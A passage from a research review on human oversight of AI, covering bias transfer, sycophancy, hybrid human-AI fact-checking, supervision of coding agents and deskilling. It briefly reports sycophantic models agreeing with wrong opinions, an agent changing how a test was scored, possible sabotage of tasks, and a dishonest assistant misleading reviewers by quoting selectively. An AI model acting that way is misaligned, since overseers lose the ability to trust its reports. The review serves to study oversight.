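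Hills ran each example more than ten times, with similar results. This shows that the question can bring out relevant information that the first answer omitted, but not that it makes answers more accurate, because Hills did not include a set of right and wrong answers to see which ones the model would change. A model that replies "yes, I could be wrong" every time doesn't help the overseer tell good answers from bad ones.

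Kraishan tested a more specific instruction by telling models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. This reduced anchoring on all five questions, but only by about 9% on average, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.057).

### People who kept the AI's error

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people keep making an AI's mistake after they stop using it. Volunteers looked at simulated tissue samples made of dark and light cells and diagnosed a fictitious disease by deciding which colour was more common. Some saw a recommendation from a supposed AI system with each sample. The recommendations were right for 50 of the 60 samples but always wrong for one kind, in which 60% of the cells were light and 40% were dark.

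The task was easy. In the second experiment, with 199 people, those working alone misjudged only 6% of that kind of sample, while those using the AI misjudged 35%. After the researchers switched the AI off, the people who had used it still misjudged 18%, compared with 5% in the other group.

People who had used the AI also applied its bias to new cases. The researchers added five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer. People who had used the AI classified an average of 2.91 of the five in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.15 for people who had not.

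A third experiment found that working alone first did not protect people. The error rate of those who did so rose from 7% alone to 37% once the AI was turned on. People who started with the AI also got 37% wrong, and still got 33% wrong after it was turned off. About 81% of participants had noticed that the AI made mistakes.

People may have stopped looking closely while they had the AI and been slow to start again, or they may have learned a wrong rule from it. The evenly split samples favour the second explanation, because carelessness alone would not make people's answers lean the same way as the AI's. But the volunteers had no prior knowledge of the disease and worked without the AI immediately after using it, so the experiments do not show how long the error would last in an experienced doctor.

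### Do warnings help?

*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments that tested warnings using the same task. In the first, some people read beforehand that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. In the other two, some people read that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misjudged the kind of sample that the AI always got wrong. Figures for the second experiment are averages of two subgroups.

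| Experiment and group | With the AI | After the AI was off |
|---|---|---|
| **First (20% error rate)** | | |
| No warning | 29% | 19% |
| Warning | 13% | 7% |
| **Second (general warning)** | | |
| No warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| Warning | about 17% | about 14% |
| **Third (general warning)** | | |
| No warning | 35% | 24% |
| Warning | 32% | 15% |
| Never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

The third experiment repeated the second and added an unassisted group. This time the warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. After the AI was turned off, warned people did not make significantly more errors than people who had never used it, whereas unwarned people did. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the warning worked, but warned and unwarned people did not differ significantly from each other at that stage.

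Warnings probably help somewhat, since warned people carried over fewer errors in all three experiments. But the warnings did not stop people from applying the AI's bias to the evenly split samples. People may already suspect that an AI makes mistakes but not know where it makes them. In the first experiment, people who were told nothing about the AI's accuracy estimated its error rate at 22%, higher than the true 17%, and still followed many of its wrong recommendations. Warning people about the specific kind of sample the AI gets wrong might work better, but an organisation can only do that if it has already found the problem.

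### How bias can pass from people to AI and back

Developers often train AI systems on human judgments, so people can also pass their biases on to the AI. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, followed a small bias in both directions:

1. Fifty people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Half the sets were sadder, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time.
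2. The researchers trained a neural network on these answers. On new sets, it chose "more sad" 65% of the time.
3. Another 50 people judged sets of faces, saw the network's answer to each one and could change their own. Before they met the network, they had chosen "more sad" about 50% of the time. By the last block of trials, they chose it 61% of the time.

The 61% includes only people's first answers, which they gave before seeing the network's answer to the same set. People had therefore become more biased themselves and were not just copying individual answers.

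The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were noisy. If the training labels are random, except that 53% of them say "more sad", the faces give no clue to the label, so the most accurate strategy is to always give that answer. When Glickman and Sharot trained a network on labels like these, it answered "more sad" every time. When the labels were accurate apart from the same 3-point bias, the network's bias stayed at 3 points.

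Participants did not become significantly more biased when other people's answers replaced the network's. They also picked up less bias from the network when they believed its answers came from a person.

Another experiment separated the effects of an AI's bias from those of its other errors. People estimated what percentage of moving dots went to the right, with three algorithms. One was accurate, one overestimated by about 25 points on average, and a noisy one made equally large errors in both directions. People's own estimates rose by about 2 points with the biased algorithm but did not shift significantly with the noisy one. Working with an AI can also improve people's own judgment. With the accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points.

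Participants rated the accurate algorithm as more influential than the biased one, although both had influenced them equally. Asking overseers how much an assistant influenced them may therefore miss cases where the influence was harmful.

Glickman and Sharot call the process a feedback loop, but they tested only one round and did not train a new network on the second group's more biased answers. A full loop could happen if a developer trains each new model on the decisions of overseers who used the last one, as with the raters who check Gemini's answers. Checking some of those decisions against the truth would help stop the bias from growing.

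### Sycophancy

An assistant can also strengthen a bias the overseer already has. Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with what a user believes or seems to believe, at the expense of the truth. It comes partly from training on human ratings. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, cite a study in which stating a wrong opinion led models to agree with it 63.7% of the time on average. In another study, models switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 14.7% of cases after the user disagreed.

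Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that evidence chosen to fit a person's beliefs can mislead even someone perfectly rational. Suppose 60 of 100 doctors suspect disease A and 40 suspect disease B. Each tells an assistant their suspicion, and it replies with facts chosen to support it. If the doctors treat these facts as independent evidence, the first 60 become surer of A and the other 40 surer of B, but the group is no closer to the truth.

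The researchers tested this with 557 people and a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. People had to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three were even, but many people first guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2". In each of three rounds, people stated their guess and their confidence in it, and the chatbot then gave another example. An example like 8, 10, 12 fits both the narrow guess and the true rule, so it can't reveal the mistake.

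| Chatbot's instructions | People who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Give even numbers from a random list | 29.5% |
| Give examples that contradict the person's guess | 14.1% |
| Praise the person's thinking | 11.8% |
| Give examples that fit the person's guess | 8.4% |
| No special instructions | 5.9% |

People using the ordinary chatbot did about as badly as those using the one told to confirm their guesses, and their confidence rose by a similar amount. This doesn't prove that the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since it may just have produced the most typical examples. The random list worked best because its examples did not depend on what the person believed. More people dropped out of that group than any other, but the gap in results is probably too large for dropout to explain.

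Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments on disagreements between people, with 1,604 participants. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model. According to Batista and Griffiths's summary, sycophantic models left people less willing to repair the conflict and more convinced they were right. People also trusted these models more and rated them as less biased. This fits the earlier finding that people trust an assistant less when it has a political slant, even though it improves their judgment.

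Deciding before seeing the AI's advice can reduce overreliance, but a sycophantic assistant that sees the first decision may agree with it. A radiologist could avoid this by recording a first reading where the assistant can't see it, then asking for evidence for and against a bleed without saying whether they found one. None of these experiments tested that procedure, but it follows from Batista and Griffiths' argument, because the assistant could not choose evidence to match a view it had not seen.

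### When several overseers use the same assistant

As mentioned earlier, averaging several people's judgments helps less if they all consult the same assistant. How much less depends on how closely their errors are correlated. If each of *n* overseers has an error variance of *s*² (their noise, squared) and any two overseers' errors have a correlation of *r*, the variance of their average is

*s*² × [(1 − *r*)/*n* + *r*]

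If nine overseers make independent errors, the variance of their average error is 0.11 *s*², where *s*² is the variance of one overseer's error. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 0.56 *s*², slightly worse than with two independent overseers. At that correlation, adding more overseers can never bring it below 0.5 *s*².

An assistant can make every overseer better and the group worse. Suppose that nine overseers and an assistant each have an error variance of 1, and that all their errors are independent. Each overseer then moves halfway towards the assistant's estimate. Half of each person's error remains and half of the assistant's is added, so each overseer's variance falls to

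0.5² × 1 + 0.5² × 1 = 0.5

Half of that variance comes from the assistant's error, which all overseers share, so the correlation between any two overseers' errors is 0.5. The variance of the group's average is 0.5 × 0.56 = 0.28, compared with 0.11 without the assistant. Testing overseers one at a time would show that the assistant had halved their error variance, even though the group's error variance would be two and a half times as large.

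A better assistant would change this result. If overseers still moved halfway toward its answer, the group would improve as long as the assistant's error variance was less than a third of one overseer's. This threshold assumes that the assistant's errors are only noise. If the assistant is also biased, half of its bias carries over to each overseer's judgment and to the group's average.

An organisation could keep some independence among its overseers by having some work without the assistant, or by averaging the answers everyone gave before consulting it. It could also give overseers different assistants, but these may make similar mistakes. In Kraishan's tests of seven models from four families, irrelevant numbers pulled every model's estimates towards them.

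## Which kinds of AI help let people check AI output

An organisation could limit the spread of an AI's mistakes by withholding the AI's verdict and giving overseers only the material they need to reach their own. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this directly in fact-checking experiments that used the same assistant throughout and varied how much of its work people saw.

### Sending the doubtful cases to people

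The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained to check one sentence at a time. It split the sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained what they implied about each claim and gave a verdict. During training, a program checked that the quotations matched the search results word for word. The correct answers came from trained fact-checkers, three for each sentence.

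Across all 1,918 sentences, the assistant was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters working alone 75.1%. Jain and colleagues combined the two by hybridization:

1. Run the model 50 times on the same sentence and discard badly formatted answers.
2. Take the most common verdict as the model's answer.
3. Take the share of runs that gave this verdict as the model's confidence.
4. If the confidence is above 0.62, keep the model's answer. Otherwise, use the majority answer of several human raters.

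This rule sent people the 280 doubtful sentences mentioned earlier, or 14.6% of the total. The gain from hybridization is the share of cases sent to people multiplied by the advantage of their majority answer over the model's on those cases:

14.6% × (71.3 − 60.5) = 1.6 points

Overall accuracy therefore rose from 87.7% to 89.3%. The researchers chose the threshold of 0.62 because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain on new sentences might be smaller.

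A weakness of the method is that more than half of the model's mistakes never reached a person, because the model was too confident in them. It got about 236 sentences wrong, but only about 111 of those were among the 280 that people checked.

### Nine versions of the same help

Jain and colleagues then tried to help people judge the doubtful sentences more accurately, comparing ten groups of about 72 raters each. One group worked alone, and another saw only the assistant's search results. A third saw those results and the selected quotations, which the paper calls evidence. Six groups saw various combinations of the assistant's reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The last group saw a short debate, with one full argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate.

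The table shows how often raters were right in five of the groups. The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row.

| What raters saw | AI right | AI wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | No significant change | No significant change | 68.7% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |
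| Debate | No significant change | No significant change | 64.9% |

(The paper also gives 69.3% for raters without help, but 67.3% fits the other figures better.)

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did best when the AI was right, but much worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Also showing them the AI's confidence did not solve this problem. Raters who saw only the evidence benefited less when the AI was right, but were not misled when it was wrong. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study also consulted sources and still became surer of wrong answers, but they had read the model's verdict first.

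Evidence was the only kind of help that significantly raised overall accuracy (*p* = 0.023), but a comparison of nine kinds could easily produce one result this strong by chance. Evidence significantly outperformed only two of the other kinds, debate and a verdict shown with its confidence. The result is plausible but needs replication.

It is also unclear why evidence did no harm when the AI was wrong. The model can reach a wrong verdict by misreading accurate quotations, and a rater who sees only the quotations may read them correctly. Evidence would probably be less safe if the quotations themselves were misleading.

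Debate may have failed because of how the researchers set it up. They had not trained the model to argue both sides, and they gave neither side a chance to rebut the other. Raters also had about twice as much text to read as raters in any other group, and may have ignored it.

Paying raters for accuracy did not remove the need for well-designed AI help. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus that doubled their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their answers right. On the sentences the AI got wrong, unaided raters did better with the bonus than without it (67.1% against 61.4%), but raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts were still misled even with the bonus.

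The best kind of help also depends on how accurate the AI is. If the effects in the table stayed the same, reasoning and verdicts would be the best option only when the AI was right on about 74% to 76% of cases. Below that range, evidence would be more useful, and above it, accepting the AI's answer every time would be more accurate than either.

### When raters had more practice

In a follow-up, 264 people used evidence to check 280 doubtful sentences. Their majority answer was right on 84.5% of them, which raised the whole system's accuracy to 91.3%. The AI and the raters together were more accurate than either alone, which is called complementarity.

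Some of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3% could have come from practice rather than from the evidence. People from the earlier experiments could take part again, and no unaided group worked at the same time for comparison.

In a later wave of experiments that did include an unaided group, unaided raters were right on 74.1% of the 280 sentences, compared with 67.3% before. Showing raters evidence no longer improved their accuracy significantly. Raters who saw everything, including the verdicts and the AI's confidence, were right 70.0% of the time, significantly less often than unaided raters.

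The whole system was 90.3% accurate with unaided raters, 90.5% with raters shown evidence and 88.9% with raters shown everything. Hybridization still helped, but assisting the raters either added almost nothing or lowered accuracy. Some of the raters' improvement may have come from people who were good at the task being more likely to continue. Either way, an organisation that tests an assistant on new staff could get a result that no longer holds once staff are experienced.

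### A test across several subjects

Fact-checking suits hybridization unusually well because people can look up the cases the AI is unsure about. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested hybridization on a much wider range of tasks, using 1,886 items from nine sources, including science questions, logic puzzles, long stories and transcripts in which an AI might be deceiving someone. The study used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and 420 online workers without special expertise.

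The researchers left out one source of test items that the model had almost mastered. On the remaining items, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the human raters' majority answer was right 49.9%. The best hybrid reached 69.3%, 0.4 points more than the model alone, or about four questions out of 952. The study was far too small to distinguish a gain of that size from chance.

People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of items, so a perfect rule for choosing between their answers would have added 8.9 percentage points to the model's accuracy. The actual rules added about a twentieth of that. On the model's least confident answers, individual people were right 28.4% of the time, compared with 37.7% for the model. Sending people the doubtful cases cannot help much if they are less accurate on those cases than the model.

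Xu and colleagues also tried showing people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On the least confident items, this raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. Accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9% where the model's own answer was right. Where it was wrong, the rise from 19.3% to 24.6% was not statistically significant.

Two suggestions mostly helped people accept correct answers, and there is no clear sign that they made people worse at catching wrong ones. The researchers describe the result as overreliance because 61% of people still adopted a suggestion when the model was wrong. But those people had so rarely been right without help that their accuracy could not have fallen much.

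Another method used a model to split each question into about nine smaller ones. People answered those the model was unsure about, and the model combined the answers. People's accuracy improved on questions about long stories, but the method got all the deception transcripts wrong. The smaller questions covered the topic of the conversation, such as gardening, but not whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. Dividing a task can therefore leave out what an overseer is supposed to check.

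### Why confidence did not find the mistakes

Hybridization needs a confidence score that is lower for wrong answers than for right ones. This property is called discrimination, and even a well-calibrated model can lack it. A model that is right on 75 of 100 cases and gives 75% confidence for every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores cannot help anyone decide which 25 cases to check.

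A common measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Xu and colleagues found an AUROC of about 0.8 on a mix of 191 questions from their test, but only about 0.5 on the transcripts that tested for deception. Adjusting the confidence scores to improve calibration did not help, since such adjustments mostly keep the answers in the same order.

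Asking a model the same question many times has a similar limit. Differences between the answers show how noisy the model is, but a biased model can give the same wrong answer every time. On one set of transcripts of AI agents that might be secretly sabotaging a task, GPT-5-mini was highly confident but right only about 59% of the time.

When deciding whether a person or the model should review a case, its subject might sometimes be a better guide than the model's confidence. In conversations where an AI tutor might be manipulating a student, people noticed attempts to obtain personal information that the model missed, while the model detected suspicious links that people missed. An organisation could send each kind of case to whichever reviewer handles it better, but these patterns come from few transcripts and may not hold for a newer model.

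### Help that reduced the number of corrections

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study by some of the same researchers. It uses 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, including possible lies by AI models and plans that might be unsafe for an AI system to carry out. The majority vote of three unaided people was right 62.5% of the time, close to the 65.3% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet.

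Combining people's answers with Sonnet's looked promising. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, so someone who always picked the correct answer when either had it would have been right 78.0% of the time. People's mistakes also overlapped less with a model's than Sonnet's did with those of Google's Gemini, which suggests that a human check can add more than a check by a second AI model.

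The researchers tested 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and human or AI raters. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, hybridization was on average 0.3 points less accurate than using the better of the two sources.

They also tested two kinds of help. With Sonnet, people saw up to three possible answers in random order, with reasons but no confidence scores. With Gemini, people reviewed a task the model had split into smaller questions. The table shows the accuracy of the groups' majority answers.

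| Kind of help | All items | Change when AI right | When AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three answers from Sonnet | 62.5% → 61.7% | +7.3 points | 36.7% → 20.6% |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 62.5% → 64.5% | +11.5 points | 36.2% → 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes. By the break-even formula, Sonnet would have had to be right on about 69% of items for its help to raise accuracy, which is slightly above its actual accuracy. The Gemini method raised overall accuracy but made people much worse at correcting the AI's mistakes, which is the part of the job that matters most in oversight.

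People did not choose well among Sonnet's answers, even though the answers were in random order and their confidence scores were hidden. On two of the datasets, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another listed answer was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% and 16% of the time. Gemini was supposed to leave the questions it was uncertain about for people to answer, but on a test of cultural knowledge it filled in 96% of them, so people were mostly reviewing its work.

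The researchers did not treat these comparisons as a randomised experiment, so the groups may have differed in other ways. They also gave the models web search when measuring the models' own accuracy on two factual datasets, but not when the models were assisting people. On one of these datasets, Sonnet's suggestions lowered people's accuracy by 26 points, and poor advice could explain much of that drop. Neither this study nor that of Xu and colleagues tested giving people evidence without a suggested answer, so the approach with the most promising result in fact-checking has yet to be tested on other oversight tasks.

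### People overseeing AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as writing and testing a program, with little human involvement, so its overseer has to judge a long series of actions as well as a final answer. In Shi and colleagues' study, unaided people correctly judged 89.7% of the unsafe agent plans in one dataset. That fell to 81.2% when people saw Sonnet's suggestions and 84.9% when they saw Gemini's smaller questions. With help, people became more accurate on safe plans, so measuring only overall accuracy could hide the decline on unsafe ones.

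In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people oversee a coding agent. Each person completed six short programming tasks. In two of them the agent wrote correct code, in two its code failed an automatic check, and in two the code passed the check but contained a hidden mistake. The instructions explained that the check covered only basic functions.

People fixed the hidden mistake in 28 of 71 tasks. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the final code at 4 or 5 out of 5. The table shows where people stopped checking.

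| What happened | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic check alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested for a different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the mistake but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the mistake but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the mistake | 28 |

Most people did check, but often with a test that could not have revealed the mistake. In one task, the agent had to calculate a customer's balance, and its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Such a test lets people check code for themselves, as a quotation lets them check a factual claim. An assistant could suggest a test without saying whether the code is correct, but in five tasks people misread the evidence even after producing it themselves.

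People fixed 27.8% of the hidden mistakes in the first round of tasks and 51.4% in the second. Their checks became better targeted, not more frequent. They had seen their first-round results before starting the second, so either practice or feedback could explain the improvement. A visible failure may also have made people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the hidden mistake. This is weak evidence because the second figure comes from only six people.

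Real agents can run for much longer than these tasks take. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human Oversight of Agentic Systems in Practice*, found that software developers oversee an agent from setup and planning through to checking the results. Help offered only at the final approval would miss much of this oversight.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, propose a second AI system that picks out an AI agent's important decisions and links each one to evidence. For example, it might point out that the agent changed how a test was scored and show the relevant line of code. They organised the agent's records into a map of what it had done and why, which helped eight AI models find important decisions and the evidence for them in most of their tests. They illustrate the system with five research tasks but do not measure whether it helps people catch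 more mistakes.

Such a system could save reviewers' attention, which is already scarce. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 agent systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. It also describes a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 points. To reach the same target of 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. Similarly accurate systems can therefore need different amounts of oversight, perhaps because one gives better signs of when it is wrong.

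Reviewing AI output can also be dull. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with students. The tutors found the task repetitive and its goal unclear, and they could not tell whether their feedback changed anything. One tutor noticed a problem in one conversation, then saw the opposite as a problem in another.

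The researchers added a filter for choosing conversations and a way to share them with other tutors. The tutors liked both features but still doubted whether the work mattered. The researchers did not measure how many of the AI's mistakes the tutors caught, so the study shows a risk to careful oversight but does not prove that accuracy fell.

### As the remaining mistakes become harder to find

The sentences in Jain and colleagues' study came from late 2023 and early 2024. Current models make fewer simple factual mistakes, so a human check is less likely to improve accuracy.

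In a hypothetical example, a model makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 cases. A rule based on the model's confidence sends 150 cases to a reviewer, including 60 of the mistakes. The reviewer corrects 60% of those mistakes and wrongly changes 10% of the 90 right answers. That fixes 36 mistakes and adds 9, so there are 27 fewer mistakes overall.

A newer model makes only 10 mistakes. The rule still sends the reviewer 150 cases, now including 6 of the mistakes, and the reviewer is as good as before. They fix about 4 mistakes but add about 14, so the final system has twice as many mistakes as the model alone. The review would still be worthwhile if each mistake it fixed were more than four times as harmful as each one it added. Otherwise, the organisation would have to send fewer cases or require stronger evidence before a reviewer can change an answer.

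This example assumes that the remaining mistakes are just as easy to spot. They may be harder to spot, because they are more likely to be ones the model makes consistently and explains well. A confidence rule will rarely send those cases to a person, and a reviewer who does see one may lack the knowledge or time to catch the mistake.

Jain and colleagues give reasons to keep people involved even when AI is more accurate. People may notice some problems that models miss, and their preferences are part of what an AI system is supposed to follow. A capable model might also deliberately sabotage the checking. Confirming that its quotations are accurate would then not be enough, because a dishonest assistant could mislead a reviewer by quoting accurately but leaving out passages that contradict the ones it chose.

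Shi and colleagues suggest that assistants should produce evidence, tests or smaller questions that let people check answers they could not have worked out themselves. In the refund test, for example, a person can see that the balance should be zero without being able to write the program. Many decisions have no such test, and it will also become harder to measure whether an assistant helps with them. Jain and colleagues could count mistakes because trained fact-checkers knew the right answers. When experts can no longer supply those answers, researchers could plant known mistakes in the AI's output, but people may find these easier to spot than the ones a strong model makes on its own.

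## Long use of AI help and what remains when it is removed

An overseer matters most when the AI fails, and failures become rarer as the AI improves. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation makes its supervisors less able to step in, because it takes away the practice they need. If a radiologist reads 50 scans a day with a tool that gets one scan in 1,000 wrong, they have a reason to overrule it only about once every 20 working days, so they get very little practice at the hardest part of the job.

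Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, cites evidence from aviation that fits this argument. Flying skills that pilots rarely practise get worse in automated cockpits, especially mental skills such as navigating and recalling procedures.

Overseers need their own skill even while the assistant is available. In the mammography experiment described earlier, experienced radiologists accepted fewer wrong suggestions than inexperienced ones, so a radiologist whose skill declines may also become worse at rejecting bad advice.

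### Measuring a loss of skill

Trattner separates two quantities that are easy to confuse:

- tool-removal cost = accuracy with the AI now − accuracy without it now
- epistemic transfer effect = later unaided accuracy after practising with the AI − later unaided accuracy after some other activity

Suppose a reviewer is right 85% of the time with an assistant and 70% of the time after it is removed. If they would also have scored 70% had they never used it, they have lost no skill, and the 15-point drop is the help the assistant gave. If they would have scored 78%, using the assistant has lowered their unaided accuracy by 8 points. The drop is 15 points in both cases, so it can't show whether the reviewer has lost skill.

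The effect of long AI use also depends on what the reviewer would have done otherwise. A reviewer could keep all their original skill and still fall behind a colleague who spent the same months practising without AI.

People showed no measurable benefit from BIT's chatbot once it was removed, but they had used it for only a few minutes. AI help can also stop being useful while people still have it. The practised fact-checkers, for example, became less accurate when they saw an AI's verdicts. Few studies have looked at longer use, and the best-known ones come from medicine.

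### Colonoscopies without AI in Poland

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The standard measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced an AI detection tool in late 2021. The tool was on for some dates and off for others, so doctors still did many examinations without it. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies before the study.

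In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without AI. The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

AI may not have caused the decline. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022 and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that this extra work might explain the decline.

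Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations with AI, which is also below the original 28.4%, though not significantly. This gives some support to Osmani's explanation, because hurried doctors or patients with fewer adenomas would lower detection both with and without AI.

Alternatively, Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors' own performance may have fallen so far that the AI only partly made up for it. They add that, if so, randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI, because doctors in the unaided comparison groups may have lost skill by using AI at other times.

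Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. Suppose that, compared with the level before AI was introduced, detection is 8.1 points higher with AI and 6.0 points lower without it. By a rough calculation, AI must then be used in at least 43% of examinations to raise detection overall (6.0/14.1). But if the unaided doctors' detection in those trials had already fallen by 6.0 points, AI raises detection only 2.1 points above its original level and must be used in about 74% of examinations (6.0/8.1).

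The decline was also uneven. By the published figures, about two thirds of it came from the five female doctors, whose detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which was not statistically significant. The centres with the highest rates beforehand had the largest declines. Unusually high rates tend to fall back by chance, and the researchers acknowledge that this could explain part of the result.

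The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was nearly the same before and after (0.062 and 0.063 per examination). Doctors may therefore have missed mainly less dangerous growths, but the study had too few advanced adenomas to confirm this.

In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe the change as "skill reallocation". When a tool takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and focus more on other parts, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They argue that this becomes unsafe if a hospital doesn't preserve the skills its staff need when the tool fails. In their reply to the letters, the Polish researchers called their work hypothesis-generating and asked for trials.

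### Later colonoscopy studies

A larger study in Norway found no lasting loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. It counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a category that overlaps with adenomas but is not the same, so the detection rates in the table can be compared along each row but not between the two countries.

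| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after starting to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI significantly helped only the inexperienced doctors. Pedersen and colleagues expected them to keep the improvement, but once the analysis allowed for differences between individual doctors, their performance without AI was about the same as at the start (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34).

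The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI when the researchers measured their performance again, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may therefore be temporary. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have relied on the AI, since they got no measurable benefit from it. The inexperienced ones were gaining ordinary experience throughout the study, which could have hidden a loss, and some did very few examinations in the last phase.

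*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) is a closer comparison with Poland, because its doctors also worked with and without AI during the same period. One Japanese centre installed AI in half of its examination rooms, and the researchers analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years. Detection without AI did not decline. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who started with high detection rates continued to improve without AI, while the others did not change significantly.

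This is evidence that alternating between working with and without AI does not inevitably weaken doctors' skills. But the study was not randomised, and three years of experience could have offset some loss. *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), by the Japanese team, states that studies of deskilling differ too much in their methods, patients and length for a definite conclusion.

Some evidence suggests that AI can even help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI scored better on quality measures when they later worked independently, but the study covered only six doctors.

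These studies suggest that a lasting loss of skill is possible, but they don't establish that it happens. Even a temporary loss could be dangerous, because an overseer has no time to readjust when a tool fails without warning.

### What people learn while an AI helps them

Randomised experiments can isolate the effect of AI better, though most are short. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence* reports three experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the second, people solved 11 fraction problems with or without GPT-5, then three more without it. Those who had used GPT-5 solved 71% of the last three, compared with 77% for the others. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, the figures were 76% and 89%.

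How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second fractions experiment, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* reports these results for the final problems:

| Group | Problems solved without AI |
|---|---|
| Mainly asked the AI for answers | 65% |
| Mainly asked for hints or clarification | 76% |
| Had the AI but reported not using it | 89% |
| Never had the AI | 77% |

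The groups had scored about the same on a short test beforehand. But people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may have been more willing to work. Nobody earned more for correct answers, and people who had asked for answers skipped 13% of the final problems, compared with 7% for people who never had the AI. Some of the difference may therefore be a loss of effort rather than ability, and the test came too soon to show whether either loss would last.

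*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. When the researchers made it cheaper to ask an AI for help, people asked more often, and those who asked did worse after the help ended. Their later skill was less closely related to how often they had asked than to how much of the reasoning they had done themselves. This too is a correlation, but it suggests that counting an overseer's requests to an assistant is a poor way to measure the risk.

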